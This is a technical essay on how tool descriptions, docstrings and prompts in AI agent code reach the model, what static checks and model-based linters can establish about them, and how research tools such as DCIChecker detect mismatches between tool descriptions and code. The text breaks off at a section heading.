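# Tool descriptions and prompts as natural-language specifications in agent code

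## How text in agent code reaches the model

A large language model receives text and writes a continuation of it. By itself it cannot look up a share price or edit a file. An AI agent is a language model that ordinary code, called the harness, runs in a loop. The harness assembles the model's input and sends it to the model. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, a request to use a function written in a conventional programming language, such as one that queries a database. These functions are called tools. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the text and sends the whole text back for another round.

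Programmers write much of that input in advance and keep it in the source code. The system prompt holds standing instructions that come before the user's request. It often begins as a prompt template, a text with gaps that the harness fills at run time. Each tool has a tool description, which is prose explaining to the model what the tool does and when to use it. Each tool also has a tool schema, a machine-readable list of its parameters and their types, usually written in JSON Schema and often including prose notes. In Python, the description often comes from the docstring, the text that programmers put at the head of a function to explain it. All such prose is called embedded text. The rendered context is everything the model reads at one step, after the harness has filled the templates and added the tool definitions.

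A programmer can rewrite every word of a docstring without changing what the function does, but if a model reads the docstring, the rewrite can change which tool an agent picks, what arguments it sends and what it refrains from doing. Code review developed around prose that only people read. When a model also reads the prose, what a reviewer can establish about it depends first on how it reaches the model.

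An agent's tools and harness often come from different authors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard proposed by Anthropic, lets a program called a server offer tools to any agent whose harness includes an MCP client. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 20 million weekly downloads of the Python and JavaScript kits for writing these servers.

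### From docstring to tool call

The function `get_historical_stock_prices` belongs to an open-source MCP server for Yahoo Finance data. Glama's *get_historical_stock_prices*, an entry in a public directory of MCP tools, gives its description and parameters. In the style of the official Python kit, with the prose cut short and a placeholder for the body, the function looks like this:

```python
@mcp.tool()
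def get_historical_stock_prices(
    ticker: str, period: str = "1mo", interval: str = "1d"
) -> str:
    """Get historical stock prices for a given ticker symbol.

    Args:
        ticker: the symbol, e.g. "AAPL"
        period: 1d, 5d, 1mo, 3mo, 6mo, 1y, 2y, 5y, 10y, ytd or max.
            Either Use period parameter or use start and end
        interval: 1m to 3mo; intraday data for the last 60 days only
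    """
    return download_prices(ticker, period, interval)
```

The line that begins with `@` registers the function as a tool. According to *Tools*, a page in the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK documentation, the SDK takes the tool's name from the function's name, its description from the docstring, and its schema from the type hints (the `str` after each parameter). A parameter with a default value becomes optional. The programmer doesn't write the schema or any protocol messages.

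Other programmers register their tools differently. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers and recognised four common patterns, which for the stock tool would come out as follows:

```python
# text in the decorator
@mcp.tool(description="Get historical stock prices ...")
def get_historical_stock_prices(ticker: str): ...

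# no text in the decorator: the kit takes the docstring
@mcp.tool()
def get_historical_stock_prices(ticker: str):
    """Get historical stock prices ..."""

# a hand-made tool object
Tool(name="get_historical_stock_prices", description="...",
     callable=get_historical_stock_prices)

# a method call
mcp.add_tool(get_historical_stock_prices, description="...")
```

The docstring pattern is the easiest to overlook, because nothing on the registration line shows that the kit will send the docstring to the model. A note that a programmer writes there for colleagues also reaches the model. Shi and colleagues found 2,170 tools, 11.3% of the total, with no description, and they suspect that some developers left the docstring out without knowing that the kit would have sent it. If a function has both a docstring and a `description=` argument, the kit sends only the argument. FastMCP and Strands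 Agents, two other frameworks for building tools and agents, also use docstrings as tool descriptions.

When an agent needs to know what a server offers, the client in its harness sends a `tools/list` message. For the stock tool the reply contains roughly this record:

```json
{
  "name": "get_historical_stock_prices",
  "description": "Get historical stock prices for ...",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
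    "properties": {
      "ticker":   {"type": "string"},
      "period":   {"type": "string", "default": "1mo"},
      "interval": {"type": "string", "default": "1d"}
    },
    "required": ["ticker"]
  }
}
```

Software on the agent's side then turns the record into text for the model. Google's *Function calling with Gemma 4*, a tutorial for one of the company's open models, shows the result for a small weather tool. The developer's own sentence, "You are a helpful assistant.", comes first, and the tool's declaration follows in the same system message, with only a marker between them. Similarly, Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the API for its Claude models builds one system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and the developer's system prompt. A tool's description therefore sits next to the developer's standing instructions, even when a third party wrote the tool.

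The text can change before it reaches the model, so a reviewer who has read the docstring has not necessarily read what the model receives. In the Gemma tutorial, the model received neither the docstring's section on return values nor the function header's default unit, celsius. The two permitted units, which the docstring lists in a parenthesis, reached the model as a machine-readable list instead of prose. Hugging Face's *Tool use*, the manual for the conversion software, warns that the software handles only one style of docstring. For the stock tool, by contrast, the published description still contains the whole `Args` section, and the schema has no notes on the parameters.

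Suppose a user asks for Apple's share prices over the last month. The model writes structured text with the tool's name and the arguments `{"ticker": "AAPL", "period": "1mo"}`. The model can only request a call, so the harness must find the request in the model's output and act on it. Google's tutorial does this with a few lines of pattern matching. In an MCP system, the client puts the request into a `tools/call` message and sends it to the server.

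Before the function runs, the server checks the arguments against the schema. In an example from the manual for the Model Context Protocol kit, a bookshop search has a parameter `limit`, which must be a whole number from 1 to 50. The kit rejects `"ten"` and 999. For 999, the model receives the message "Input should be less than or equal to 50" and can try again with a smaller number. The protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), states that clients should pass on errors that a model could correct, such as a date in the wrong format. Error messages are therefore also embedded text, and a badly worded one misleads the agent when it is trying to correct a mistake.

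The check enforces only what the schema specifies. The stock tool lists the valid periods in prose, but its schema requires only a string. The value `"last March"` would therefore pass, and any error it caused would occur inside the function.

The body of the function runs only after the check, and it is the one part of the tool that the model never receives. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* states that a language model never sees the code inside the function. An agent with access to the server's files could open the source, but tool calling does not send it. The demonstration functions in these manuals show the consequence. Google's `get_current_weather` returns 15 degrees and sunny for every location. Asked about Tokyo, the model called the function and reported that weather. Asked whether Seoul was good for running, it reported the same weather and recommended a run. Hugging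 Face's equivalent always returns 22, and its model gave 22°C as the temperature in Paris.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, put the situation formally. They write a tool as

$$t_i = \langle name_i,\ desc_i,\ schema_i,\ impl_i \rangle$$

where $impl_i$ is the implementation, the code that runs. The model has access only to $\mathcal{M}_i = \langle name_i, desc_i, schema_i \rangle$. For a user's query $q$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, the selected tool is

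$$t^* = \arg\max_{t_i} P(t_i \mid q, \mathcal{M}_i; \theta)$$

and $impl_i$ appears nowhere in the expression. The formula is neater than practice. A model reads all the tool definitions together, so a tool's chances depend on its neighbours' descriptions as well as its own. It may also choose no tool. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* gives the example of a user who asks whether to bring an umbrella: the agent might call the weather tool, answer from general knowledge or ask where the user is. But the omission of $impl_i$ is accurate, and most of the difficulties with embedded text go back to it.

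### The missing start and end

The stock tool's description tells the model to use either `period` or "start and end", but the tool has no `start` or `end` parameter. Glama's entry lists only `ticker`, `period` and `interval`.

The sentence probably came from the documentation for yfinance, the Python library for Yahoo's data that the server relies on. The list of valid periods and the remark about 60 days of intraday data appear almost word for word in yfinance's *PriceHistory class*, where `start` and `end` are real parameters with a date format and defaults. It looks as if someone copied the library's text into the new tool but left out those two parameters. Another author's server has a Glama entry, also titled *get_historical_stock_prices*, with the same description, including the stray sentence. That tool also has two parameters, `page` and `export_path`, that the description omits.

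In a scenario from Hasan and colleagues, Alex, an engineer at a financial institution, connects the server to a model to build an assistant that answers questions about portfolios. In development, it handles requests such as the last month of prices well. After release, users start asking questions like "What happened around last March?", and answers slow down and costs rise. In the logs, the model repeatedly calls the tool with a broad `period`, sometimes several years, and then has to read all the data returned. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to the tool's description, which gives neither proper names nor a date format for `start` and `end`, so the model falls back on `period`, the only time parameter the description defines. After Alex's team switches to a modified copy of the server, whose description lists `start_date` and `end_date` in the form yyyy-mm-dd, the model starts requesting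 only the dates it needs.

The `period` parameter counts back from today. In early December, the shortest listed values that reach back to March are `ytd` (the year to date) and `1y`. Either one returns well over 200 daily rows, when the question is about only some twenty of them. If the model is unsure which March the user means, `2y` or `5y` is the cautious choice.

Hasan and colleagues present this as a scenario to motivate the measurements in the rest of their paper. They give no call counts for it and no side-by-side runs of the old and new text. The scenario also mixes two changes, because the modified server has new parameters as well as new wording. It no longer offers `period`, so a model would have had to send dates however poorly the text explained them. They conclude that the fault was a specification problem in the description, but that seems to be only half of the problem. The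 original function had no way to accept a request for March alone, so no wording could have made one succeed. A better description could have stated that the tool only looks back from today, and the agent might then have warned the user or tried another tool.

It is also unclear from the text what happens if a model follows the stray sentence and sends `start` and `end` anyway. JSON Schema allows an object to contain properties that the schema does not list, unless the schema forbids them. The schemas in the Python kit's manual do not forbid them, so such a call might pass the check. If the kit then drops the unknown arguments, the function runs with its default period, and a user who asked about March gets results for the last month instead.

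For comparison, the data company Kensho has a price tool with real date parameters, and its description includes worked examples. Kensho's *Source code for kfinance.domains.prices.price_tools* pairs the question of how Meta's stock performed in 2020 with the matching call, which has a start date of 2020-01-01 and an end date of 2020-12-31. The description agrees with the parameters and gives the model an example to copy.

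### Documentation, specification, instruction

The stray sentence misinforms a programmer who reads the file, is false of the code, and may push an agent towards worse requests. These are separate faults, and they correspond to three roles that the same text can play. As documentation, it informs a human reader; as a specification, it is true or false of the code; and as an instruction, it affects what an agent does. Hasan and colleagues distinguish specification from instruction in much the same way when they describe the "dual nature" of tool descriptions. Docstrings already served as documentation before there were agents to read them.

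A description-code inconsistency is a mismatch between a tool's description and what its code does, which makes it a failure of specification. The behavioural effect of a piece of text is the difference it makes to what the agent does across the situations in which people use that agent. This effect measures the text as an instruction, and it can be large or zero whether the text is true or false.

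A comment in a tool's source code can give programmers true and important information without reaching the model. Hugging Face's *Tool Use, Unified* contains a temperature function that returns 22.0, with a comment on the same line saying that the temperature is sometimes not 22 and that the bug is low priority. The software that prepares the tool's definition ignores the code and comments below the docstring, so the agent receives only the statement that the function gets the temperature at a location. If the programmer moved the comment's words up into the docstring, they would become part of the model's input.

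A false tool description can still work as an instruction to the model. Shi and colleagues inspected a real tool whose description offers local weather forecasts but whose code looks up currency exchange rates. The description fails as a specification, but a model asked about the weather has every reason to pick the tool, and the user would then get an exchange rate. Shi and colleagues infer this outcome from the code and do not report a run. In a run with Google's constant-weather function, whose docstring is also false, the model called the function and passed on its answer without expressing doubt.

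A description can also be true but contain more than specification. Suppose a developer adds to the stock tool's description that thousands of analysts rely on it, which is true, and that it is the best first choice for any question about prices. The function has not changed, and no test of it could confirm or refute the new sentence, but an agent with several price tools now has a reason to prefer this one. Wang and colleagues single out this situation, in which two tools have equivalent implementations and different descriptions, and argue that the description then mostly determines the choice. Their experiments on wording support this. A reviewer who checked only whether the description matched the code would approve the sales claim, or at most call it irrelevant, although it may affect the agent's behavior more than any other sentence in the description.

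The Model Context Protocol specification does not fully reflect this distinction. It defines the description field as a "human-readable description of functionality", which is wording that suits documentation. The same page later advises that a shopping-basket tool's description state how long a basket lasts, so that the model can see this when deciding whether to create one. That statement is a fact about the code, and its purpose is to affect the model's decision.

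The roles matter for review because programmers' usual checks were made for code. Static analysis examines code without running it. One form, type checking, tests whether values fit their declared types, for example whether a caller passes a number where a function expects a string. Another form, linting, searches source code for likely mistakes or poor style, such as an unused variable. These checks run before any model is involved, when the sentence about start and end is only part of a string.

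## What type checkers, linters and static analysers can establish

The argument that these tools cannot evaluate embedded text has four premises:

1. A static tool derives properties of a program from the program's text, under the fixed rules of the programming language.
2. Under those rules a tool description is a string, and any string is as valid as any other.
3. The effect of a description depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and on everything else in the rendered context.
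4. Nobody knows a method for deriving that effect without running a model.

If all four are true, a static tool cannot establish how a description affects behaviour, however good its rules become. It can still check other things about the text, and some of those checks are useful.

### A description is a string

A type checker run on the stock tool can confirm that every caller in the code passes a string as `ticker`. The type rules treat the docstring only as a string, so the type checker's report would be the same if a programmer replaced the docstring with unrelated text.

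The tool schema follows similar rules. JSON Schema (2020), the specification of the schema language, requires only that the value of `description` be a string. It classes the keyword as an annotation, which attaches information to data without affecting which data pass. The standard's reference page, *Annotations*, says that such keywords are not strictly for validation. A working draft of the next version, *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), separates validation and annotation further. A validator attaches annotations only to values it has already accepted, and software may skip the annotations altogether. A harness could therefore delete every description from its schemas and still accept and reject exactly the same calls.

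Some JSON Schema keywords look like rules but are annotations. In the 2020 specification, validators don't enforce `"format": "date"` unless someone turns the check on, so by default a `start_date` parameter with that format would accept "last March". The `default` keyword doesn't make a validator fill in a missing value either.

Python's documentation describes an option, `-OO`, that removes a program's assertions (built-in sanity checks) and docstrings. Setting the environment variable `PYTHONOPTIMIZE` to 2 does the same. For most programs, losing the docstrings makes no difference, but an agent that takes its tool descriptions from them loses those descriptions.

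The framework determines what the model then receives. LangChain, a widely used framework, raises an error if a tool function has no docstring. A test from its code base, reproduced in the code index Supermodel Tools, expects the message "Function must have a docstring". Anthropic's Python kit continues with an empty description, according to the test in Supermodel Tools' *test_function_without_docstring()*. OpenAI's agent kit records the description as `None`, Python's value for "nothing", according to code in its documentation page *Function schema*. An agent built with either of those two kits could start normally and choose among its tools by their names and parameters alone. These examples concern functions that never had a docstring, but a running program cannot distinguish them from functions whose docstrings `-OO` removed. A programmer can avoid the problem by passing the description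 as an ordinary argument, which `-OO` leaves in place. In LangChain, that argument takes precedence over the docstring, according to *tool*, the manual page for its registration function.

Python's developers knew about this kind of dependence before tool-using agents were common. A thread on their mailing list, Python-Dev (2021), contains the complaint that `-OO` is unusable because some programs rely on docstrings as data. Its example is PLY, a tool for building parsers, whose users write grammar rules in docstrings. The premise about strings therefore needs a small qualification, since text that is only a string to Python may follow the strict rules of another language, and a checker for that language can then find errors in it. But tool descriptions are in English, and nobody has written down rules that determine what an English sentence will make a model do.

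### Approximation in ordinary code

Static analysis of ordinary code also faces questions that it cannot answer exactly. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. Analysers are useful all the same, because they approximate. Let $B(p)$ be the set of things that a program $p$ can do when it runs, and let $A(p)$ be the set that the analyser calculates. The analysis is sound if

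$$B(p) \subseteq A(p)$$

When $A(p)$ contains no error, $B(p)$ can't contain one either. The price is false alarms, since $A(p)$ may include errors that could never happen.

Suppose a bookshop search contains these two lines:

```python
limit = min(limit, 50)
rows = fetch(limit * 2)
```

Whatever value `limit` starts with, the analyser can establish that it is at most 50 after the first line, so the function never requests more than 100 rows. It can do this because the language defines what `min` and `*` do to every number, and the analyser can use those definitions to calculate what they do to a whole range. No comparable rule defines what the sentence "Use this tool for recent prices" does to the range of calls that a model might make.

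One sound approximation does exist for an agent: assume that the model may reply with any text at all. Whatever the analyser then proves about the harness holds for every possible prompt. If the only registered tools read share prices, and their code does nothing else, the agent can't use them to sell shares. No rewording can change that. This is a strong guarantee, and for dangerous actions it is worth more than any instruction in a system prompt. But it is strong because it ignores the prose. For two descriptions $d$ and $d'$,

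$$A(\text{harness with } d) = A(\text{harness with } d')$$

provided that no ordinary code depends on the wording. The analyser can therefore tell a reviewer what the agent could do under both versions, but nothing about the difference between them.

In Wang and colleagues' formula, tool choice depends on the model's weights and the context. The docstring contains neither the weights nor the user's query, and the query doesn't exist until someone types it. Even a linter with a copy of the weights would have to either run the model, which gives an answer for one input at a time, or use a shortcut that covers untried inputs. The last premise is that no such shortcut is known. Unlike Rice's theorem, this premise describes only current knowledge, so a discovery about how models work could overturn it.

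### What a script can check

The simplest check is whether a tool has a description. This check would have found the tools without descriptions in Shi and colleagues' collection, and LangChain enforces it by raising an error when a description is missing.

Unfilled gaps in a prompt template are almost as easy to find. In this example the programmer has supplied a date and forgotten the currency:

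```python
PROMPT = "Today is {today}. Report prices in {currency}."

PROMPT.format(today="5 December")        # stops with an error
PROMPT.replace("{today}", "5 December")  # leaves "{currency}" in the text
```

With `replace`, the model receives the literal text `{currency}` and has to interpret it. A script can catch both mistakes before the program runs by comparing the names in brackets with the names that the code supplies. It can't check whether the code supplies the right currency.

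Scripts can also compare parameter names in the prose with those in the code. LangChain has an option, off by default, that rejects a docstring if its `Args` section lists a parameter the function lacks. The stock tool would pass this check because every entry in its `Args` section belongs to a real parameter, and the stray reference to "start and end" is inside the note on `period`. A stricter linter could search all the prose for parameter names, but "start" and "end" are common English words, so most of its warnings would be false.

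A related technique marks text from outside the program, such as a web page or a customer's email, and traces it through assignments and function calls to the point where the harness sends the prompt. This can reveal that a stranger's words may end up among the developer's instructions, but not whether the model would obey them, which depends on the model's behaviour. Tool descriptions from an MCP server are also outside data. They arrive while the agent is running, so an analyser that has only the harness's source code can establish that a description will enter the prompt but cannot inspect its wording.

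*A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompt defects into six groups: specification and intent, input and content, structure and formatting, context and memory, performance, and maintenance. A script can find a few of these defects, such as an unclosed code block or a prompt that is too long, but most require someone to understand the text. No particular word would let a script detect the paper's example of an ambiguous instruction, "Make it better", or its example of conflicting instructions, a request for a code summary with extensive detail.

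Static analysis is better suited to the code around a prompt than to the prompt itself. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine poor practices in programs that call language models. Its analyser, SpecDetect4LLM, parses each Python file into a syntax tree and applies one rule per practice. It found at least one of the nine practices in 73.5% of 692 open-source projects. In a sample of files that the researchers checked by hand, 91.3% of its reports were correct, and it found 71.8% of the poor practices present.

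All nine practices concern the call to the model. They include not limiting the reply's length and leaving the temperature, which controls how random the output is, at the provider's default. The one most closely related to the prompt's wording is omitting the system message, but the rule for it checks only that a message is present, so any system message would pass, whatever it says.

Another of the nine concerns how a program names the model it requests. It can use a general name such as `gpt-4o`, which the provider may later point at a newer version, or a dated name that stays with one version. With the general name, the weights can change, which can alter the effect of a description that nobody has edited. SpecDetect4LLM can't determine what the description does, but it can report that the model version isn't fixed.

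How much of the prose's quality do such checks cover? Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, studied skill files, which contain instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for them. From 29 online guides they derived 26 "skill smells", each a breach of some piece of common advice. Five of these needed only a script:

- a body of more than 5,000 words
- a name of more than 64 characters
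- a description of more than 1,024 characters
- XML tags in the description
- a backslash in a file path

Hong and colleagues checked 238 skill files for five smells that a script can detect. The most frequent, the backslash, occurred in three files, two others occurred once each, and the remaining two never occurred. They used a language model to look for 21 other smells that require understanding the text, and it found 11 of these in more than half of the files. The scripted smells may be rare partly because the sample came from popular repositories, whose authors may be more careful than most, and partly because a limit that a script can count is easy to respect. The smells are departures from advice, and the study did not measure whether they harm an agent's work. Even so, passing all five scripted checks establishes very little about a skill file, because it can still have many of the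 other smells.

### Enumerated values and strict output

Programmers can move some of the prose into the part of the schema that the server enforces. If the stock tool's programmer writes its list of valid periods as an `enum`, the server accepts only those exact values and rejects "last March" before the function runs.

Some model providers also offer strict output, which applies the schema while the model is writing. A model writes its reply in small pieces called tokens, and at each step the provider's software can exclude every token that would break the schema. For example, if the model has written `"period": "1` so far, the software allows only tokens that lead to one of the listed periods beginning with 1, which are `1d`, `1mo`, `1y` and `10y`. A finished call therefore fits the schema. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues recommend a schema wherever a program expects structured data from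 a model, but they advise programmers to validate the result anyway, because the model may refuse or the call may fail in some other way.

Schema validation guarantees only the form of a tool call. If a user asks about Apple's share price last March, a call for Meta's prices over the last five days is still valid. The working draft of JSON Schema requires a validator to accept or reject a value based only on the schema and the value, so a validator that also considered the user's question would break the standard.

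A strict list can even hide a misunderstanding. If the parameter accepts any string, the model might send "last March", get an error and report to the user that the tool can't help. Strict output forces the model to choose a listed period, so the call succeeds and the mistake ends up in the answer instead of the error log. Lists are still useful because they prevent many malformed calls, but a fall in rejected calls doesn't show that the agent is making better ones.

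### Two one-word edits

Suppose the stock tool has been improved along these lines, and that its description now includes a sentence about confirming the company:

```python
Period = Literal["1d", "5d", "1mo", "3mo", "6mo", "1y",
                 "2y", "5y", "10y", "ytd", "max"]

@mcp.tool()
def get_historical_stock_prices(
    ticker: str, period: Period = "1mo"
) -> str:
    """Get historical stock prices for a given ticker symbol.

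    You may ask the user to confirm the company first.
    """
    return download_prices(ticker, period)
```

In Python, `Literal` lists the permitted values, and the kit turns it into an `enum`. One programmer changes `"1mo"` in the list to `"1m"`, perhaps confusing it with the tool's `interval` parameter, where `1m` means one minute. Another changes "may" to "should" in the docstring.

| Check | `"1mo"` becomes `"1m"` in the list | "may" becomes "should" |
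|---|---|---|
| Type checker | Error: the default value `"1mo"` is no longer in the list | No error |
| Ordinary linter | No warning | No warning, unless the line is now too long |
| Check of the schema itself | Valid, but the default breaks a recommendation of the standard | Valid |
| Check of each call | Rejects `"1mo"` and accepts `"1m"` | Accepts and rejects the same calls as before |
| Data-flow analysis | A new value can reach `download_prices` | No change |

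The edit to the list triggers a warning immediately, and the programmer can see what is wrong without running an agent. If the edit went unnoticed, the model would read the new list and send `"1m"`. The call would pass the server's check but fail inside the function, because yfinance has no such period.

None of the checks in the table flags the edit to the docstring, and they would give the same results if it said "must", "should never" or something unrelated to the tool. The edit might make the agent ask every user a question before it fetches a price, or it might change nothing, if the model already asks or the system prompt discourages questions. A reviewer can guess which is more likely, but these checks can't tell them.

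Static checks can't fully establish that a change to the list is safe, because the model also reads its values as text. If a programmer added a valid period such as `3y` to a tool that supported it, every check could pass, and the agent might still start requesting three years of prices where it used to request one.

### The Arbiter study

The strongest evidence against the argument comes from *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026), a study of the system prompts of three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Mason reports 21 conflicts and similar faults in the Claude Code prompt. He calls 20 of them statically detectable and writes that a compiler could catch them without a language model. If so, static analysis can establish a good deal about what a prompt means.

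Mason first divided the 1,490-line prompt into 56 blocks. Each block was labelled by topic, scope (the tools or subjects it governs) and modality (whether it commands, forbids, advises or informs). Five rules then compared blocks in pairs. One of them looks for a command and a prohibition with the same scope. Comparing every pair under every rule would have taken about 15,680 evaluations, but the labels ruled out most pairs in advance and left between 100 and 200.

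The four most serious findings concern TodoWrite, the agent's to-do list tool. The general part of the prompt requires the agent to always use it, but the instructions for committing code and opening pull requests forbid it. Another 13 findings are overlaps, where the prompt repeats a rule in two or three places with slight differences. For instance, the requirement to read a file before editing it appears in a general section and again in the definitions of two tools. Two findings involve unclear priorities. The last two involve hidden dependencies, and one is the exception to Mason's count. In planning mode the agent may not use its file-editing tools, and a general rule forbids it to edit files through the command line, so it has no permitted way to edit files.

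The code compares labels that come from Mason's understanding of English. He had to read "use VERY frequently", understand it as a command and record that it was about TodoWrite. After that, a few lines of code can find a prohibition with the same scope. Type checkers also depend on annotations that people write, so this doesn't fully answer Mason, but a type checker tests those annotations against the code. If a programmer declares that a function returns a number and it returns a string, the checker reports an error. If Mason had labelled a piece of advice as a command, his method would not have detected the mistake.

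The figure of 20 is also hard to reconcile with Mason's own table of rules, which assigns only two of the five rules to plain Python, the ones for priority markers and word-for-word duplication. The rule for overlapping scope, the category with 13 of the 21 findings, uses a language model. The figure is therefore an estimate of what a compiler could do with labelled blocks, and no compiler produced it. The same 21 findings are both the result and the standard for judging it, and Mason acknowledges that no second person labelled the prompt.

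In October 2026 he published corrections to a separate part of the study, in which a series of language models read each prompt with deliberately vague instructions to note anything interesting. Each model also received its predecessors' notes. They produced 152 findings across the three prompts for 27 cents. He had originally written that this process continued until three models in a row voted to stop, that a person had reviewed the findings and that the models had confirmed one another. According to the corrected version, the stopping rule applied in full only to Claude Code, and nobody recorded verdicts on individual findings. The models could not have confirmed one another, because they were instructed not to repeat earlier findings. For the same reason, the claim that different models discover different kinds of fault is now only a hypothesis. The corrections do not change the count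 of 20 out of 21, but they leave no estimate of how many of the 152 findings are correct.

Mason didn't measure what the agents did, and he notes that a contradiction in a prompt may or may not lead to wrong behaviour. The TodoWrite contradiction might not, because people often state a general rule and then an exception, as in "always lock the door" and "never lock it during a fire drill". A model that reads the ban on TodoWrite as an exception for commits would follow both instructions as they were probably intended. Finding out whether a model reads it that way requires running the agent.

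When a prompt consistently puts "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" in capitals next to the name of a tool, a simple search can find pairs of sentences that may conflict. Searches could be much better if prompt writers labelled each block with its scope and modality. These checks would find possible conflicts in the text, but would not establish how any of them affects the agent.

Mason also wrote a fully mechanical parser for Arbiter, which breaks a prompt into sections, lists and paragraphs and reports which of them were added, removed, changed or moved between versions. In 49 recorded sessions of Claude Code, prompts from the same version differed only in the section on the working environment, which includes details such as the date and the current folder. For the rest of the prompt, checking the stored text was therefore enough to check what the model received. Between versions, however, tool definitions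 moved out of the prompt and into a separate field of the request, and their share of the prompt fell from 35% to 13%. A linter that read only the prompt would have missed the definitions that moved.

### Linters that use a language model

A linter can use a language model to detect problems that string matching can't. Hong and colleagues did this for the 21 skill smells that no script could find. For each smell, their detector gives Qwen3.6-27B a definition, one example that has the smell and one that doesn't, and the model outputs yes or no. Compared with labels that two of the researchers had made by hand for 53 files, about four in five of the detector's reports were correct, and it found about four in five of the smells.

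The differences behind that average are large. Checking by hand, the researchers found that 57% of their 53 files failed to highlight important warnings, while the detector reported this problem in 81% of the 238 files. They found that 36% of their files offered several alternative tools without recommending one, while the detector reported only 8%. If both sets of files came from the same pool, chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps of this size. The detector seems to apply some of the definitions more strictly than the people who wrote them, and others more loosely.

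A warning from such a linter is one model's judgement about text that another model will use. The linter doesn't apply fixed rules to the text, so a clean report lacks the guarantee of a sound analysis. A warning can still be a good lead. In Mason's study, a model flagged that the form Gemini CLI uses to condense a long conversation has no field for preferences the user has asked the agent to save, which anyone can confirm by looking at the form. Mason concludes that the preferences are bound to disappear, but that also depends on whether the harness keeps a copy elsewhere and adds it back. He treats a bug report from Google as independent confirmation, although by his own account the report was about condensing that got stuck in an endless loop, and the repair included no mention of saved preferences.

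A model-based linter also has prompts embedded in its own code. Those in Hong and colleagues' detector include definitions and examples, and changing "may" to "should" in one of them could alter the detector's results for hundreds of files without causing a type error.

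## Whether a description is true of the code and the environment

One real MCP tool submits orders to an exchange called MAX. According to its description, a confirmation prompt ensures that no order goes through without the user's approval, but the code submits the order straight away. Shi and colleagues, who found the tool, could tell that the description was false by comparing it with the code, without running an agent. This comparison doesn't show whether the false description changes what an agent does.

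A description's accuracy is easier to check than its influence, but checking it still takes a reader who understands English. Some of the facts that make a sentence true or false are also outside the code.

### What counts as an inconsistency

Shi and colleagues write a tool as $T = (D, C)$. $D$ is everything the model can read about the tool, including its name and schema, and $C$ is the code. They use $\Phi$ for the tool's functions and $\Psi$ for its effects on the surroundings, such as changed files or data sent elsewhere. A description-code inconsistency (DCI) is then

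$$DCI(T) := (\Phi_{claim} \neq \Phi_{act}) \vee (\Psi_{act} \nsubseteq \Psi_{claim})$$

A tool is inconsistent if its actual functions differ from those its description claims, or if it has an effect that the description doesn't disclose. Leaving out a function and inventing one both count as faults, but the rule for effects covers only omissions, so a description that warns of a file change that never happens doesn't break that rule.

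The definition has seven subtypes, which Shi and colleagues illustrate with variations on a file-search tool:

| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name" | Searches cloud storage as well |
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches local files only |
| Misclaimed function | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the named file |
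| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches local files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk before searching |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name" | Gives every user full access to the folder, then searches |
| Data leakage | "Search local files by name" | Searches, then uploads the query to a remote server |

The stock tool's stray sentence about "start and end" is an overclaim, since it offers a choice of dates that the code can't accept.

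The definition doesn't fit ambiguous descriptions well. "Process local files" is true of a tool that searches local files, but it would also be true of a tool that deletes them. Counts based on this definition therefore include some descriptions that are vague but not false.

Even a specific description can be ambiguous. Another real tool has the description "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR", and its code uploads the file to an external service. Shi and colleagues take the description to mean that the conversion happens locally, so they count both an overclaim and a data leak. But "local" comes right before "PDF file", so it could just as well mean that the file is on the user's machine. On that reading, the description doesn't overclaim, but the upload is still a data leak because the description doesn't mention it.

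### How DCIChecker compares text with code

Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker to apply the definition to thousands of tools. The program collects the evidence by static analysis, then uses a language model to evaluate it.

DCIChecker first searches a server's source code for the four registration patterns. For each tool, it extracts the name, schema and description, and finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool. That function may do little of the work itself. A PDF converter's upload code, for instance, could be in a helper function in another file. DCIChecker therefore follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep, and puts all the code into one bundle. It skips common utilities, such as Python's math and JSON modules.

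The bundle also contains a list of calls that often have side effects, such as network requests, file deletions and reads of stored passwords. The list includes any web address that is fixed in the code, but has only a placeholder for an address the program works out while running.

The three-level limit leaves out little of a project's own code. Shi and colleagues found that only 4.7% of the calls at the limit led to more functions from the same project. Another 43% led into external libraries, whose code the bundle doesn't include, so the model has to judge those calls by their names and arguments.

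Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reads the description and the bundle twice, once to decide whether they are consistent and once to look for inconsistencies, with the same list of subtypes in both prompts. If the two answers match, DCIChecker accepts the result. If they differ, even if only about the subtype, the model receives both explanations in a third prompt, with instructions to arbitrate and disregard trivial discrepancies.

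The arbitration is necessary because the wording of the question makes a large difference. Shi and colleagues tested the two prompts on 400 real tools that they had labelled by hand, 197 of them inconsistent, using the same model, code and definitions. With the prompt about consistency, the model found 47% of the inconsistent tools. With the prompt about inconsistency, it found 100%, but about one in five of its reports was a false alarm. The two prompts gave different answers for 153 of the 400 tools. With arbitration, DCIChecker found 192 of the 197 inconsistent tools and raised eight false alarms.

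The researchers also made 280 inconsistent pairs of descriptions and code by having a model alter accurate pairs and choosing the best results by hand. The prompt about consistency had a recall of 92% on these, so real inconsistencies seem to be a good deal subtler than artificial ones. DCIChecker as a whole found 263 of the 280 and did worst on ambiguity, where it found 26 of 40.

### What it found in real servers

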